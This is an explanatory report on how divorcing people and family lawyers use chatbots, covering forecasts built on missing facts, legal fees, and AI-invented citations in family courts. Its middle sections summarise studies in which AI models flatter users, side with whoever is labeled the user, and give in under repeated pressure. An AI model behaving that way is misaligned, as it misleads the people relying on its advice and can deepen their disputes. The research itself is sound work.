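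The researchers did not test whether the advice was correct, so the participants may sometimes have preferred the better answer. ChatGPT's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against the lawyers' 170, and used more complex language, which readers may have mistaken for expertise. Some pairs of answers conflicted. When a homeowner asked about a council's objection to a metal fence, ChatGPT advised complying, but the lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits generally needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property has special protection.

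The experiments did not include divorce, and participants had nothing at stake when they gave ratings on a website. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) looked at Reddit users who described getting legal advice from AI. Most reported acting on it and did not mention verifying it first. Some may have checked without saying so, and people who post about chatbot advice on Reddit may not be typical of people going through a divorce.

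## Missing facts and one-sided accounts

A chatbot can state the law correctly and still forecast a divorce badly, because the result also depends on the facts. Stenlund relayed one such case from the Wall Street Journal. An American business owner who wanted to lower the support he was paying his former partner asked a chatbot, which told him he had a good chance of winning. His finances turned out to be more complicated than the chatbot had accounted for. The court began to reconsider the payments only after additional lawyers and a forensic financial review, in which accountants trace money through personal and business records.

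Stenlund doesn't report what the man typed, which facts were missing, or whether the court eventually lowered the payments. The chatbot may have been right that he had a case, since the court started to reconsider. But its answer apparently didn't prepare him for how much he would have to prove.

A forecast like this can fail because the user leaves out a fact without realizing it matters, because the other spouse's account is missing, or because the chatbot tends to agree with the user. These problems need different remedies, since a chatbot that never flattered users would still lack information about a bank account they forgot to mention.

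### Facts the user leaves out

Business owners are especially likely to leave out something important, because a court may count more as income than they pay themselves. Suppose a Canadian couple separates after ten years together, with no children. The husband owns a building company and takes a salary of $90,000. The wife earns $40,000 as a part-time nurse. If she is entitled to support, Canada's advisory guidelines for couples without dependent children suggest a yearly amount of

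(1.5% to 2%) × years together × (higher income − lower income)

up to a cap. The incomes differ by $50,000, so the range is $7,500 to $10,000 a year, and a chatbot could do this calculation perfectly.

But the company also made a $100,000 profit, which the husband left in its account. He does not mention it, because he thinks of it as the company's money. A Canadian judge can treat all, some or none of that profit as his income. Counting all of it raises the range to between $22,500 and $30,000, and counting half gives $15,000 to $20,000.

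The missing fact therefore changes a number in the formula and also raises a question for the judge's discretion, such as whether the company needs the money for equipment or the husband is keeping it there to look poorer. The husband would have to know about that discretion to see why the profit was worth mentioning.

A chatbot could ask the husband for the missing facts. *What ChatGPT can’t tell you about your divorce*, by JMW, an English law firm that sells divorce advice, argues that a family lawyer asks questions "that an AI tool may not know to ask". A current chatbot might well ask about company profits if the husband mentions that he owns a business. If he types only his salary, there is much less to prompt that question. Nobody appears to have measured how often chatbots ask such questions about a divorce.

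### The other spouse's version

Even a user who tells a chatbot everything he knows can give a misleading account. Suppose the husband now mentions the profit, but adds that his wife could earn $70,000 if she worked full-time and prefers not to. He may sincerely believe this. The wife would say that she gave up a full-time job when they moved for his company, and that the hospital near their new home has only part-time shifts.

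Judges can base support on what a spouse could reasonably earn, so a chatbot would be right to tell the husband that his wife's choice to work part-time might reduce what he owes. But that depends on why she works part-time, and the judge will hear her explanation as well as his. If she sacrificed her career for the marriage, her claim to support may also be stronger. The chatbot could not get the hospital's letter about its shifts by questioning the husband, however carefully it did so.

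Stenlund makes the same criticism of chatbots, which tend to start from the user's description without asking for material from the other side. This is a particular weakness in family cases because spouses often disagree completely about what happened.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy can make both problems worse, since a chatbot that leans toward its user is less likely to question the account. The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026), which found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had blamed the poster in every case, but on average the models said the poster was not in the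 wrong in 51% of them.

The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI reply that either supported or blamed them. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. People who got the sycophantic version rated themselves more in the right, by about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 7 in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 10%. Yet they trusted the sycophantic version more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

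These figures probably overstate the effect of replacing neutral advice with sycophantic advice, because neither experiment included neutral advice. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from that chatbot making people doubt themselves. The researchers also chose fairly low-stakes conflicts and did not ask anyone to negotiate. Someone who is surer of being right may well be slower to accept a settlement, but the experiments did not test this.

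Two other results are more relevant to divorce. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. Participants also described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so users may not notice that its advice is one-sided. Anthropic found a similar pattern when it analyzed 1.5 million conversations, as The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports. In rare cases the conversations undermined users' ability to make decisions, and users at first rated those conversations positively.

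Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) also measured sycophancy. It examined about 38,000 conversations, out of a million held in March and April 2026, in which users asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. In a typical case, Claude agreed that the user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

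A question about divorce could count as a legal question or a relationship question. Anthropic put these in separate categories, and named only relationships and spirituality as exceptions to the generally low rate. A chatbot may therefore give a more balanced answer to "Will a judge lower my support?" than to "Was I wrong to leave?", although people going through a divorce often ask both in the same conversation.

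Users also pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21%) than in those about other topics (15% on average). Across all topics, the sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% where the user did not. Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The test was hard because the new model had to continue real conversations in which older versions had already been sycophantic. But Anthropic graded its own product with its own software, and says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

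Other research also raises concerns about longer conversations. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash on 2,400 short prompts about romantic problems and followed each reply with "Are you sure?" Both models became more likely to accept the user's premises in the second reply, though Gemini's tendency to endorse the user's moral position grew much less. Phrasing the problem as a question instead of a statement made no consistent difference, but wording that presupposed the user was right had a stronger effect. These results are rough because the automated graders often disagreed with human graders about whether a reply had accepted a premise.

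A chatbot should change its forecast if the husband produces his company's accounts, but not because he insists for the third time that his wife is lazy. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, distinguished giving in to pressure from responding to new evidence. They tested eight widely used models on 500 scenarios, with another AI playing the user over five messages. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure, and their replies became cold and dismissive when they were instructed to put accuracy first.

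Sycophancy is especially hard to spot on questions of judicial discretion. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) examined the written reasoning behind models' sycophantic answers. On questions with a definite answer, the reasoning often contradicted its own conclusion, which an attentive reader could catch, but on questions without one, the main sign of sycophancy was one-sidedness. In a dispute over spousal support, even a reply in which every sentence is true can favor the husband by dwelling on his wife's qualifications and leaving out the move.

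### The same separation described by each spouse

Suppose both spouses in the example consult the same chatbot. The husband gives his salary of $90,000, leaves out the profit and says his wife could earn $70,000. The wife reports his salary and the full profit, a total of $190,000, and her actual earnings of $40,000. Using the same formula and making no errors of law, the chatbot would give him a range of $3,000 to $4,000 a year and her a range of $22,500 to $30,000.

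A good reply would warn each of them that the figure depends on disputed facts. But there is evidence that chatbots often support both sides of a conflict. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) used 1,000 pairs of stories from *ELEPHANT*, a test of sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues (2025). Each pair describes one conflict from both sides. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes a "much-needed night" with coworkers. They asked the model to answer, without explanation, whether the narrator of each story was at fault.

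Klem and Peters collected the answers in April and May 2026, through both the public apps and the developer API. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators.

| Model | Public app | Developer connection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Most research on sycophancy uses the developer connection, so it would have underestimated how sycophantic three of these four models are for ordinary users. The apps' results were fairly stable, matching on all three attempts for 91% of the pairs. They do not show how often a chatbot would support both spouses in a real divorce, where it can explain its answer and express doubt instead of giving a one-word verdict.

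Some of the double acquittals in these figures may reflect agreement with the user, but the two stories also emphasize different things, and a fair-minded person who heard only the mother's version might clear her too. To separate these causes, Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 disputes, some about custody, and always gave the model both sides' accounts in full. They changed only the order of the accounts and which one was labeled "my side" or "their side."

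Two older models still favored whichever side was labeled as the user. For GPT-4.1, swapping the labels changed the log odds of supporting a given side by 9.34 on average. In an evenly balanced dispute, a shift that large would take the model from about a 99% chance of supporting one spouse to about a 99% chance of supporting the other. The effect varied a lot between disputes, and GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that a model can be biased toward its user even when it has the other side's account.

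It doesn't follow that two spouses with chatbots must end up further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes a simple mathematical model of two people who start with different expectations and each consult a sycophantic AI. In plain notation, the gap between them changes by

w × [2 × (t − e) − G]

where G is the original gap, w is the weight they give the advice, t is how far the AI tilts each answer toward its user, and e is how much tilt the users expect and discount. If they discount it correctly, t − e is zero and the gap shrinks.

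Suppose the husband expects to pay $10,000 a year and the wife expects $22,000, a gap of $12,000, and both give the chatbot's answer half the weight. If the chatbot tilts its answer by $4,000 in each spouse's favor and neither discounts the tilt, the gap still shrinks to $10,000. If the tilt is $8,000, the gap grows to $14,000. Flattery widens the gap only if the part they fail to discount is more than half the original gap.

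However, this calculation assumes that the AI has the same evidence for both spouses. In the example, they supplied different facts, and the midpoints of the ranges the chatbot suggested were $3,500 and $26,250. Giving those figures half the weight would widen the gap from $12,000 to about $17,400, even without any flattery. Couples like this one would benefit more from both spouses having the same financial documents than from a less sycophantic chatbot.

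Family lawyers complain that the result is unrealistic expectations. Hindin made this complaint, and Solicitors Journal's *AI impacts legal disputes during divorce* reports it from Britain too. In the Chambers article, the English solicitor Robert Webster calls the difference between what clients think they know and their real legal position an "expectation gap". Outside family law, Dave Jochnowitz of Outten & Golden complained that ChatGPT tells clients "You got a killer case", according to ABA Journal's *Are more clients turning to artificial intelligence for legal advice?*.

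But clients had unrealistic hopes long before chatbots. To measure how much chatbots add to these hopes, researchers would need to record what clients expected before and after asking one, and compare both sets of expectations with the eventual settlement or judgment. No such study of divorce seems to exist.

### How lawyers correct the first account

Lawyers also hear one side first. At a first meeting, the husband's lawyer has only his word about the company and his wife's job, and a lawyer who wants to be hired has a reason to sound hopeful. The difference between a lawyer's advice and a chatbot's comes mostly from what happens after that meeting.

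The lawyer asks for tax returns, bank statements and the company's accounts, partly because the husband will have to produce them anyway for financial disclosure. The accounts show the $100,000 profit. The wife's lawyer then sends her sworn financial form and her answer to the application. Her answer explains the move and the part-time shifts. A competent lawyer would tell the husband that $3,000 a year is very unlikely and that $15,000 or more is a real possibility. If the case continues, a judge may give both sides a similar warning at a conference. Something similar happened to the business owner in Stenlund's article, but late, when the forensic review examined his finances.

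Much of this correction comes from court procedure rather than the lawyer's special insight. A chatbot could also revise its forecast if the husband gave it the accounts and his wife's answer, though sharing those documents raises privacy problems. The greater danger is acting on a chatbot's forecast before the documents arrive. A client who hides an account can mislead a lawyer as easily as a chatbot, at least until the other side finds it.

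Users can also ask a chatbot to argue the other spouse's case, which should at least bring up factors that a one-sided answer left out. The husband might learn, for example, that a judge could count his company's profit. How he asks may matter, because when Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be biased in the user's favor, it became significantly biased against the user. They greatly reduced the bias by hiding which side was the user's. They replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", asked a fresh copy of the model, and passed its answer back to the original. Both models were still more willing to accept the fresh copy's answer when it favored the user.

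A person could do something similar by opening a new conversation, calling the spouses A and B, and asking which missing facts would most change the forecast. It would help to paste in the other spouse's own messages if possible, because a summary would still be one person's version. But the chatbot cannot supply the hospital's letter if neither spouse has mentioned it.

Ain has found that some clients arrive better informed, and a client who has already read about the relevant factors may see more quickly why a lawyer wants the company's accounts. *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that some clients check their lawyer's work with a chatbot. They could catch a mistake this way, since lawyers overlook facts too, but the chatbot may have seen much less of the file than the lawyer.

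Webster adds that clients who have read a confident chatbot answer may mistake a solicitor's caution for incompetence, when the solicitor is cautious because the judge still has so much to decide. Cooke (2026), in *Your client has already asked AI. Use it*, argues that firms will earn more trust by reading and correcting a client's chatbot analysis than by dismissing it. In the husband's case, that would mean going through the chatbot's calculation with him, agreeing that the formula is right, and then adding the profit.

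## Whether chatbot advice raises or lowers the legal bill

If the husband's lawyer goes through the chatbot's calculation with him, as Cooke recommends, the husband pays for the lawyer's time. Many family lawyers say this kind of correction makes chatbot advice expensive. The lawyers in Stenlund's article warn that AI-written filings and mistaken legal arguments create extra work and raise clients' costs. In Solicitors Journal, Sally Powell of the English firm Tees Law says clients who arrive believing they are "definitely entitled" to something get into unnecessary conflict and pay higher fees. Other divorce lawyers have seen chatbots save their clients money.

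### The lawyers' argument

The argument is that clients who use chatbots send their lawyers more material, that the lawyers have to read and check it at an hourly rate, and that little of it helps the case. If all of that is true, the client pays more and gets almost nothing in return.

Some lawyers outside family law report receiving large amounts of AI material from clients. Davies, who defends criminal cases, sometimes receives 20 pages of AI research from a client who has one question. LawFuel's *The AI-Armed Client Sees Lawyers Rewriting Their Fee Agreements* (2026) describes the experiences of two Australian tax lawyers. Tania Waterhouse sent a client a routine draft of her advice. The client asked a chatbot what was wrong with it and returned it full of questions and flowcharts. David Marks, a Queensland barrister, received what he called "300 pages of nonsense."

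The best evidence for family law is a Cordell & Cordell survey in which 80% of lawyers had received AI material from clients. This doesn't show that clients now send more in total, because the firm has no earlier figure for comparison and divorcing clients wrote long emails before chatbots existed. Ippolito (2026), in *When clients bring AI to the lawyer*, sees bringing AI material to a lawyer as a more elaborate version of a habit that began when the internet arrived. An increase is still likely, because writing 20 pages used to take a client a weekend and now takes a minute or two, though the lawyer still takes as long to read them.

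Some family lawyers charge a fixed fee instead of an hourly rate, so their firms bear the cost of the extra reading, at least at first. The Financial Times' *Clients’ barrage of AI-generated queries risks pushing up lawyers’ fees* reports that firms may raise their fixed prices if the flurries of emails and letters continue. Clients who never use a chatbot would then help pay for those who do. An hourly lawyer can also choose not to charge for some of the reading, though how often this happens is unknown.

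The claim that little of the material helps has the weakest support. In LawFuel's article, Blacks Solicitors, a firm in Leeds, described complications rather than savings, and only one in ten Victorian lawyers found clients better informed. But Sanford Ain told Washingtonian that clients who have done their reading occasionally suggest ideas that may help the lawyer. Ippolito thinks some AI material is useful, some is dangerous, and most is somewhere in between. If so, the lawyer has to read the material to find out which is which.

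Some clients use chatbots hoping to reduce their legal bill. Lawyers told the Law Gazette that clients increasingly try to cut costs by doing much of the legal work themselves and using a lawyer for little more than the firm's letterhead. This saves less than they expect, because a lawyer is responsible for any letter they sign and must check it first.

### Why a lawyer can't just ignore the document

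American lawyers work under state rules that mostly follow the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.1 requires competence, including the "thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary" for the case, as quoted in the Daily Journal's *Your new co-counsel*. The association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, adds that a lawyer who relies on or submits AI output without an appropriate degree of checking could violate that duty. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* also says that lawyers are fully responsible for their work, whether or not AI helped create it. The Ohio Board of Professional Conduct's *Ohio Ethics Guide* tells lawyers to verify AI output against the original sources.

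These documents are mainly about lawyers' own use of AI, but the same reasoning applies to a client's chatbot draft once the lawyer puts any of it into a contract or court filing.

Before that point, the duty to communicate matters more. The Model Rules require lawyers to keep clients informed and respond to reasonable requests for information, and Ontario's rules also call for competent, thorough and prompt service. A client who asks whether 13 revisions should go into a marriage contract is asking for legal advice, so the lawyer has to respond somehow.

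The document may also contain a fact that the lawyer needs. For example, item 9 on the list might say that the client's parents should get back the $200,000 they lent for the house, when the client has never mentioned a loan. The loan would affect the client's financial disclosure and perhaps the whole property calculation. A lawyer who deleted the list unread would miss it, and the client might later sue for negligence.

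However, none of this requires a lawyer to write an opinion on every sentence. The lawyer can skim the document for new facts and ask the client which points matter. Alabama's guidance also lists reasonable fees among the existing duties that apply to AI. A lawyer who spent half a day rebutting a list when the client only wanted a quick opinion might have trouble justifying the charge.

### What a 13-item list could cost

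Suppose a Toronto lawyer receives a list like Benmor's and spends 20 minutes on each of the 13 items. In that time the lawyer reads the item, compares it with the rest of the contract, checks it against Ontario's Family Law Act and writes a sentence or two of advice. Suppose also that the lawyer charges C$600 an hour. Both figures are assumptions. The review then takes

13 × 20 minutes = 260 minutes, or about 4.33 hours

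and costs

(260 ÷ 60) × C$600 = C$2,600

The review would cost much less with a cheaper lawyer. A sample agreement in Texas Bar Practice's *Attorney Fee Agreements and Miscellaneous Forms* sets the lawyer's rate at US$300 an hour, which would bring the cost of the review to US$1,300.

Whether the client comes out ahead depends on how much of the lawyer's time the chatbot saves elsewhere. If it saves s hours, the bill changes by

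hourly rate × (4.33 − s)

The client breaks even when s is 4.33 hours, whatever the lawyer's rate. A higher rate only makes the gain or loss larger.

This assumes that the lawyer would have done the saved work personally. Assistants often do the sorting and copying in a divorce, at a much lower rate. At the Texas rates, a US$1,300 review costs as much as 26 hours of an assistant's work. A client who uses a chatbot both to put receipts in order and to rewrite the contract could save many hours of an assistant's time and still pay more.

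Clients can reduce the cost substantially by sending their lawyer less. The table is based on 20 minutes for each revision or question, plus 10 minutes to read a summary.

| What the client sends | Lawyer's time | Cost at C$600 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 revisions, each to be checked | 4 hours 20 minutes | C$2,600 |
| A one-page summary and the three revisions that matter most | 1 hour 10 minutes | C$700 |
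| One question | 20 minutes | C$200 |

The time in the middle column is also the break-even point for each row. A client who asks one question breaks even if the chatbot has saved 20 minutes, and a client who has already learned what equalization means might well have saved that much. Saving more than four hours is much harder. The summary is also risky because the client might leave out the revision that mattered, or the item with the loan in it.

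A good suggestion from a chatbot can be worth far more than an hour of a lawyer's work. In the earlier example, the treatment of the family home shifted $150,000 between the spouses. A C$2,600 review would be worth paying for if it had at least a 1.7% chance of catching a mistake of that size that the lawyer would otherwise have missed. But a competent family lawyer is unlikely to overlook the family home.

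A chatbot's effect on negotiations could also change the client's costs by much more than the price of having a lawyer read its output. The earlier settlement example assumed that a trial would cost each side $40,000. If a chatbot's forecast makes a trial 6.5 percentage points more likely, the client's expected costs rise by another $2,600, while an equal drop in the likelihood produces an expected saving that covers the whole review. Powell's complaint about inflated expectations is mostly about this cost, which is the hardest to see on a bill because an invoice doesn't show which charges the client would have avoided by accepting a reasonable offer.

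### Where chatbots save money

The clearest testimony about savings concerns messages to the other spouse. Sean Schmergel, who has helped clients write emails at a lawyer's hourly rate, told Washingtonian that such a tool "probably saves people a lot of money." If a lawyer spends 15 minutes on each message, writing 17 or 18 takes as long as checking the 13-item list. A couple with children and a bad relationship could easily exchange that many difficult messages in a few months.

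The client saves that money only if they would otherwise have paid a lawyer to edit the messages. Most people probably just send the angry version. They may still benefit from a chatbot's help, because hostile messages between parents have hurt the outcome in some of Schmergel's custody cases. OurFamilyWizard, an app that lawyers often recommend to separated parents, has flagged messages with a bad tone for years, and its new AI version also suggests neutral wording.

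Organizing records could save more, because financial disclosure accounts for so much of a case's cost. Jill Seiferth, who has reservations about AI as a source of legal advice, suggests using it to go through receipts and work out child-related expenses for a financial statement. *Can I Use ChatGPT for My Divorce?*, published by the English law firm Myerson, explains that solicitors sometimes ask clients to supply information themselves so that the clients don't have to pay for meetings and note-taking, and that ChatGPT can help them present it. The lawyer must still check the totals, but checking a table usually takes much less time than building one from a box of receipts.

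The other likely saving comes from using chatbots for basic explanations. Myerson's examples include the steps in a financial application and what a Form E is, which English spouses use for financial disclosure. Powell also accepts that AI can help clients understand terminology and prepare a list of questions. A client who has done this can spend a first meeting on the facts of the case.

Some clients will both save and lose money by using chatbots. Seiferth says the second-guessing she sees in clients who keep consulting AI often costs them more. A client might use a chatbot to write calmer messages for free, then pay for three extra calls about whether to trust the lawyer's plan.

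### What has been measured

Almost all the evidence about clients' bills is testimony. There seems to be no study comparing what divorcing clients paid with and without a chatbot. Such a study would have to account for people with a hostile spouse or complicated finances, who probably ask a chatbot more questions and would have had larger bills anyway.

Lawyers have financial interests on both sides of this question. Clients who learn the basics from a chatbot no longer pay a lawyer to explain them, so lawyers have a reason to criticize chatbots. But clients who send 13 items for checking are buying more than four hours of work, so a lawyer who bills by the hour gains from the habit lawyers complain about, provided the client pays. A lawyer's hourly billing therefore doesn't show whether the complaint is true. Schmergel's remark deserves more weight than most because the savings he described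 come from work that lawyers like him would otherwise bill for.

Many family lawyers use the same tools as their clients. *AI for family law* (Jhean) reports on a 2026 survey of 177 family law professionals by 8am, a company that sells AI and case management software to law firms. In the survey, 69% personally used general-purpose AI and 55% used AI daily or several times a week, while 21% never used it. Only 25% of their firms had adopted AI made for legal work. Cost may be one reason. *AI is reshaping family law practice, but attorneys worry about DIY research* (Stashenko, 2026) points out that most family practices are small and may be unable to afford the more sophisticated legal tools.

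AI use looks similar in other branches of the profession. The State Bar of Texas's *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) puts the share of the state's lawyers who use AI at 62%, up from 30% two years earlier, with ChatGPT the most popular tool. Penton's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of attorneys at law firms use AI at least once a week.

Some family lawyers see real value in AI, including Bettina Hindin, who warns clients about unrealistic expectations. She told Stashenko that it can pick out suspicious spending in financial records that would take staff hours to find, although it "makes a lot of mistakes". Cordell & Cordell's chief executive, Joseph Breda, wants lawyers to use AI to work "smarter", while the firm's report calls relying on AI alone in a family case exceptionally dangerous. These positions are compatible if a lawyer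 checks the AI's work and catches its mistakes. Clients could then reasonably ask why their lawyer's use of AI hasn't reduced the bill.

The time savings so far seem modest. In the 8am survey, 42% of users reported better work but no measurable hours saved, and another 13% reported neither benefit. Thirty-two percent saved one to five hours a week, and 10% saved six to ten. The midpoints of those ranges give an average of about 1.8 hours a week per user, or less than three minutes a week per client for a lawyer with 40 clients. Checking one 13-item list would use up more than two weeks of one client's share. Respondents estimated their own savings, and 8am has a reason to want large numbers, which makes the modest result more believable.

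A lawyer could also use AI to check the client's list. If this cut the work from 20 minutes an item to eight, the review would take 104 minutes and cost C$1,040. But Manrique and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, so the lawyer's AI might miss an error that the client's chatbot introduced.

Even when lawyers save time, clients may not pay less. The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) reports that Clio found AI was raising billable hours. This could mean lawyers fill the time they save with other paid work. Clients have so far put little pressure on lawyers to charge less. According to the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026), only 6% of respondents in 8am's wider legal industry survey said clients were explicitly pushing for AI-related price cuts.

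Two courts have considered the argument that AI should make legal work cheaper, though not in divorce cases. *AI and Legal Costs* (Lee, 2026) describes an American federal appeal in which the losing side argued that the winners' lawyers should have billed fewer hours because they had used AI. The court rejected this on October 30 for lack of evidence. Earlier that year, a judge in England's Patents Court was asked to cut a party's budget for document disclosure because AI should make it cheaper, and refused for similar reasons. A client who wants to challenge a divorce bill this way would probably need to show what the lawyer did with AI and how long it took, rather than argue that AI is generally fast.

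Lee also reports that two English tenants without a lawyer paid £124 a month for a year (£1,488 in total) for an AI legal research service and won their appeal against a housing association. The High Court made the association reimburse the subscription. Divorcing spouses are unlikely to be reimbursed in this way, because in English disputes over divorce finances each side normally pays its own costs.

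### How firms have changed their terms

The two firms in Robert's summary raise AI with new clients before starting work. Samanth Kompa, the Ontario employment lawyer, has spoken frankly with clients whose AI research led them to want legally invalid claims against managers or co-workers. Ippolito would ask for more detail, including which tool the client used, what prompts they typed, and what answer they got about their legal position. The prompts show which facts the client left out. In the earlier example, a lawyer reading them would quickly see that the husband had given only his salary.

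Other lawyers have changed their fee agreements. Waterhouse added what she calls an "AI slop clause" for clients who run her work through AI. Marks reserves the right to pause a matter until he and the client agree on the cost of assessing the AI material. An agreement like Marks's protects clients better, because a client who is told that a review will cost C$2,600 can still decide to ask one question instead. A clause that simply charges extra for AI material may encourage clients to hide where it came from, making it harder for the lawyer to know what to check.

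Professional rules already push firms to explain such charges early. Thomson Reuters quotes Opinion 512 as requiring lawyers to communicate the basis for a fee at the outset, preferably in writing, and to explain any charge for AI tools before making it. The State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* (2026) replaced the state's 2023 advice. Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026) summarizes the new guidance as requiring hourly bills to reflect the time actually spent, treating general AI subscriptions as the firm's overhead, and suggesting that firms consider covering AI in their engagement terms. A California lawyer who drafts a letter in ten minutes with AI therefore can't charge for the hour it used to take.

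Davies advises clients to write to their lawyer before a call, setting out the decision they face, the facts they think matter and what worries them most, using AI to find the words if that helps. If a chatbot mentioned an alarming deadline, they should name it and attach the notice they received. Anyone who has already acted on a chatbot's answer should tell the lawyer what they did. Clients should also ask what could change the lawyer's advice, which invites the lawyer to raise facts the chatbot never asked about.

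The Toronto homeowner in the earlier example could replace the whole list with one question: "If we separate, can I make my spouse move out of my house?" The lawyer can explain Ontario's rule on possession of the home in a few minutes, and the answer might settle several of the 13 revisions before anyone pays to have them checked.

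## AI-written documents in family courts

A lawyer who receives a chatbot's list of revisions can check it before using it. Self-represented litigants, who conduct their cases without a lawyer, can file a chatbot's text unchecked, which leaves the judge and the other spouse to check it. The text may contain false information, such as a citation to a case that does not exist, or there may be too much of it. These problems need different solutions, because checking citations would not stop a spouse from filing many pointless motions with accurate citations.

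### Charlotin's list of false citations

Most figures on false citations come from a public list kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. Stenlund reported that by early November 2026 Charlotin had identified 148 family law decisions in which judges noted invented citations or other AI errors, more than 100 of them from 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 entries on October 12 in the full list, which covers every area of law, so family law makes up roughly 7%.

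Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin includes some unconfirmed cases as a judgment call. The court doesn't have to punish anyone or establish which program the party used. Many entries record only a warning, and in Vaquill's figures for American lawyers, about four out of five entries list the tool as "implied" or "unidentified".

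A false citation in a divorce therefore reaches the list only if someone notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin or a reader who sends in cases finds the decision. Peter Henderson, a Princeton researcher quoted in Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, says that the opposing side generally flags fake cases, and that courts with heavy caseloads and a less adversarial process may miss more of them. That description fits a family court in which neither spouse has a lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) adds that opinions from state trial courts, which handle the great majority of American cases, rarely appear in the legal database Westlaw. American divorces begin in those courts, so the 148 decisions are probably a small fraction of the total.

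The increase is also hard to interpret. Charlotin found fewer than 48 family decisions from all the years before 2026, then more than 100 in about ten months. The number of recorded cases is

filings with false content × share that a judge notices and writes about

and both may have grown. If each grew by half, the count would be 2.25 times as high, although the number of bad filings had risen by only 50%.

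Judges and opponents probably now catch more of the misuse. In March 2026, one of Florida's appeals courts told parties to report false citations by the other side. Charlotin has also built a program that checks references, and it found at least two hallucinations in a Kansas brief that the court had not determined to contain any. Charlotin's workload might hold the count down; he told Bloomberg Law, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, that keeping up the list was "starting to feel a bit too much". Actual misuse has very likely increased as more people use chatbots, but the list can't show by how much.

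Neither Stenlund nor Vaquill divides the family cases between lawyers and self-represented people. Across all American entries, Vaquill counted 885 from self-represented litigants (about 60%) and 587 involving lawyers (about 40%). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) had reported the same split in June, when the American total was 1,058. The self-represented share may be higher in family law. In February, Bath and Farthing's *Artificial intelligence and the Family Courts* (2026) discussed the three reported English family cases about AI, all involving people without lawyers. On the other hand, most family lawyers work in small practices, and Stanford CIS (2025) found that 90% of the law firms in Charlotin's data were solo or small practices.

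These shares don't show which group makes more mistakes per document, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents either group files.

### The Florida divorce with 145 motions

The best-known example of excessive filing is the Florida man from the November reports, who filed at least 145 motions. He represented himself in his divorce until May 2026, when an appeals court barred him from filing anything more without a lawyer's signature.

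Stenlund does not name the case, but it is probably *Avery v. Beauzil*, which Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal decided on May 27. The state, month and penalty match. According to *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*, an article by the Florida law firm RumbergerKirk, the court told its clerk to reject any further filings from the man unless a member of the bar had signed them. The court also required him to find a lawyer for his pending cases or face their dismissal. On one of his arguments, the judges wrote that they had often seen the same AI hallucination and that "seeing it at all is too often."

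*Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI* (Perez, 2026), a report from the day of the ruling, describes filings with misleading arguments and false citations. The ADA is the Americans with Disabilities Act. In August, another Florida appeals decision, *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), summarized *Avery* as barring the man "due in part to" AI hallucinations. If Perez and *Avery* concern the same divorce, the court was reacting to the filings' false content as well as their volume.

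It is less clear whether AI produced the 145 motions. Maariv says that the man filed them and later submitted documents running to hundreds of pages, but it mentions AI's help only with the later documents. People with a grievance and enough free time were filing large numbers of motions long before chatbots, and this man may have been that kind of litigant. A chatbot would have made it easier for him to continue.

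On November 18 the same court imposed this penalty again, barring Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction, from filing without a lawyer's signature. Hill (2026) reports in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* that Jones had sent a trial court more than 70 documents since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. Hill does not describe the case as a family matter. The panel called abusive AI filing "a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice."

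### What the filings cost the other spouse

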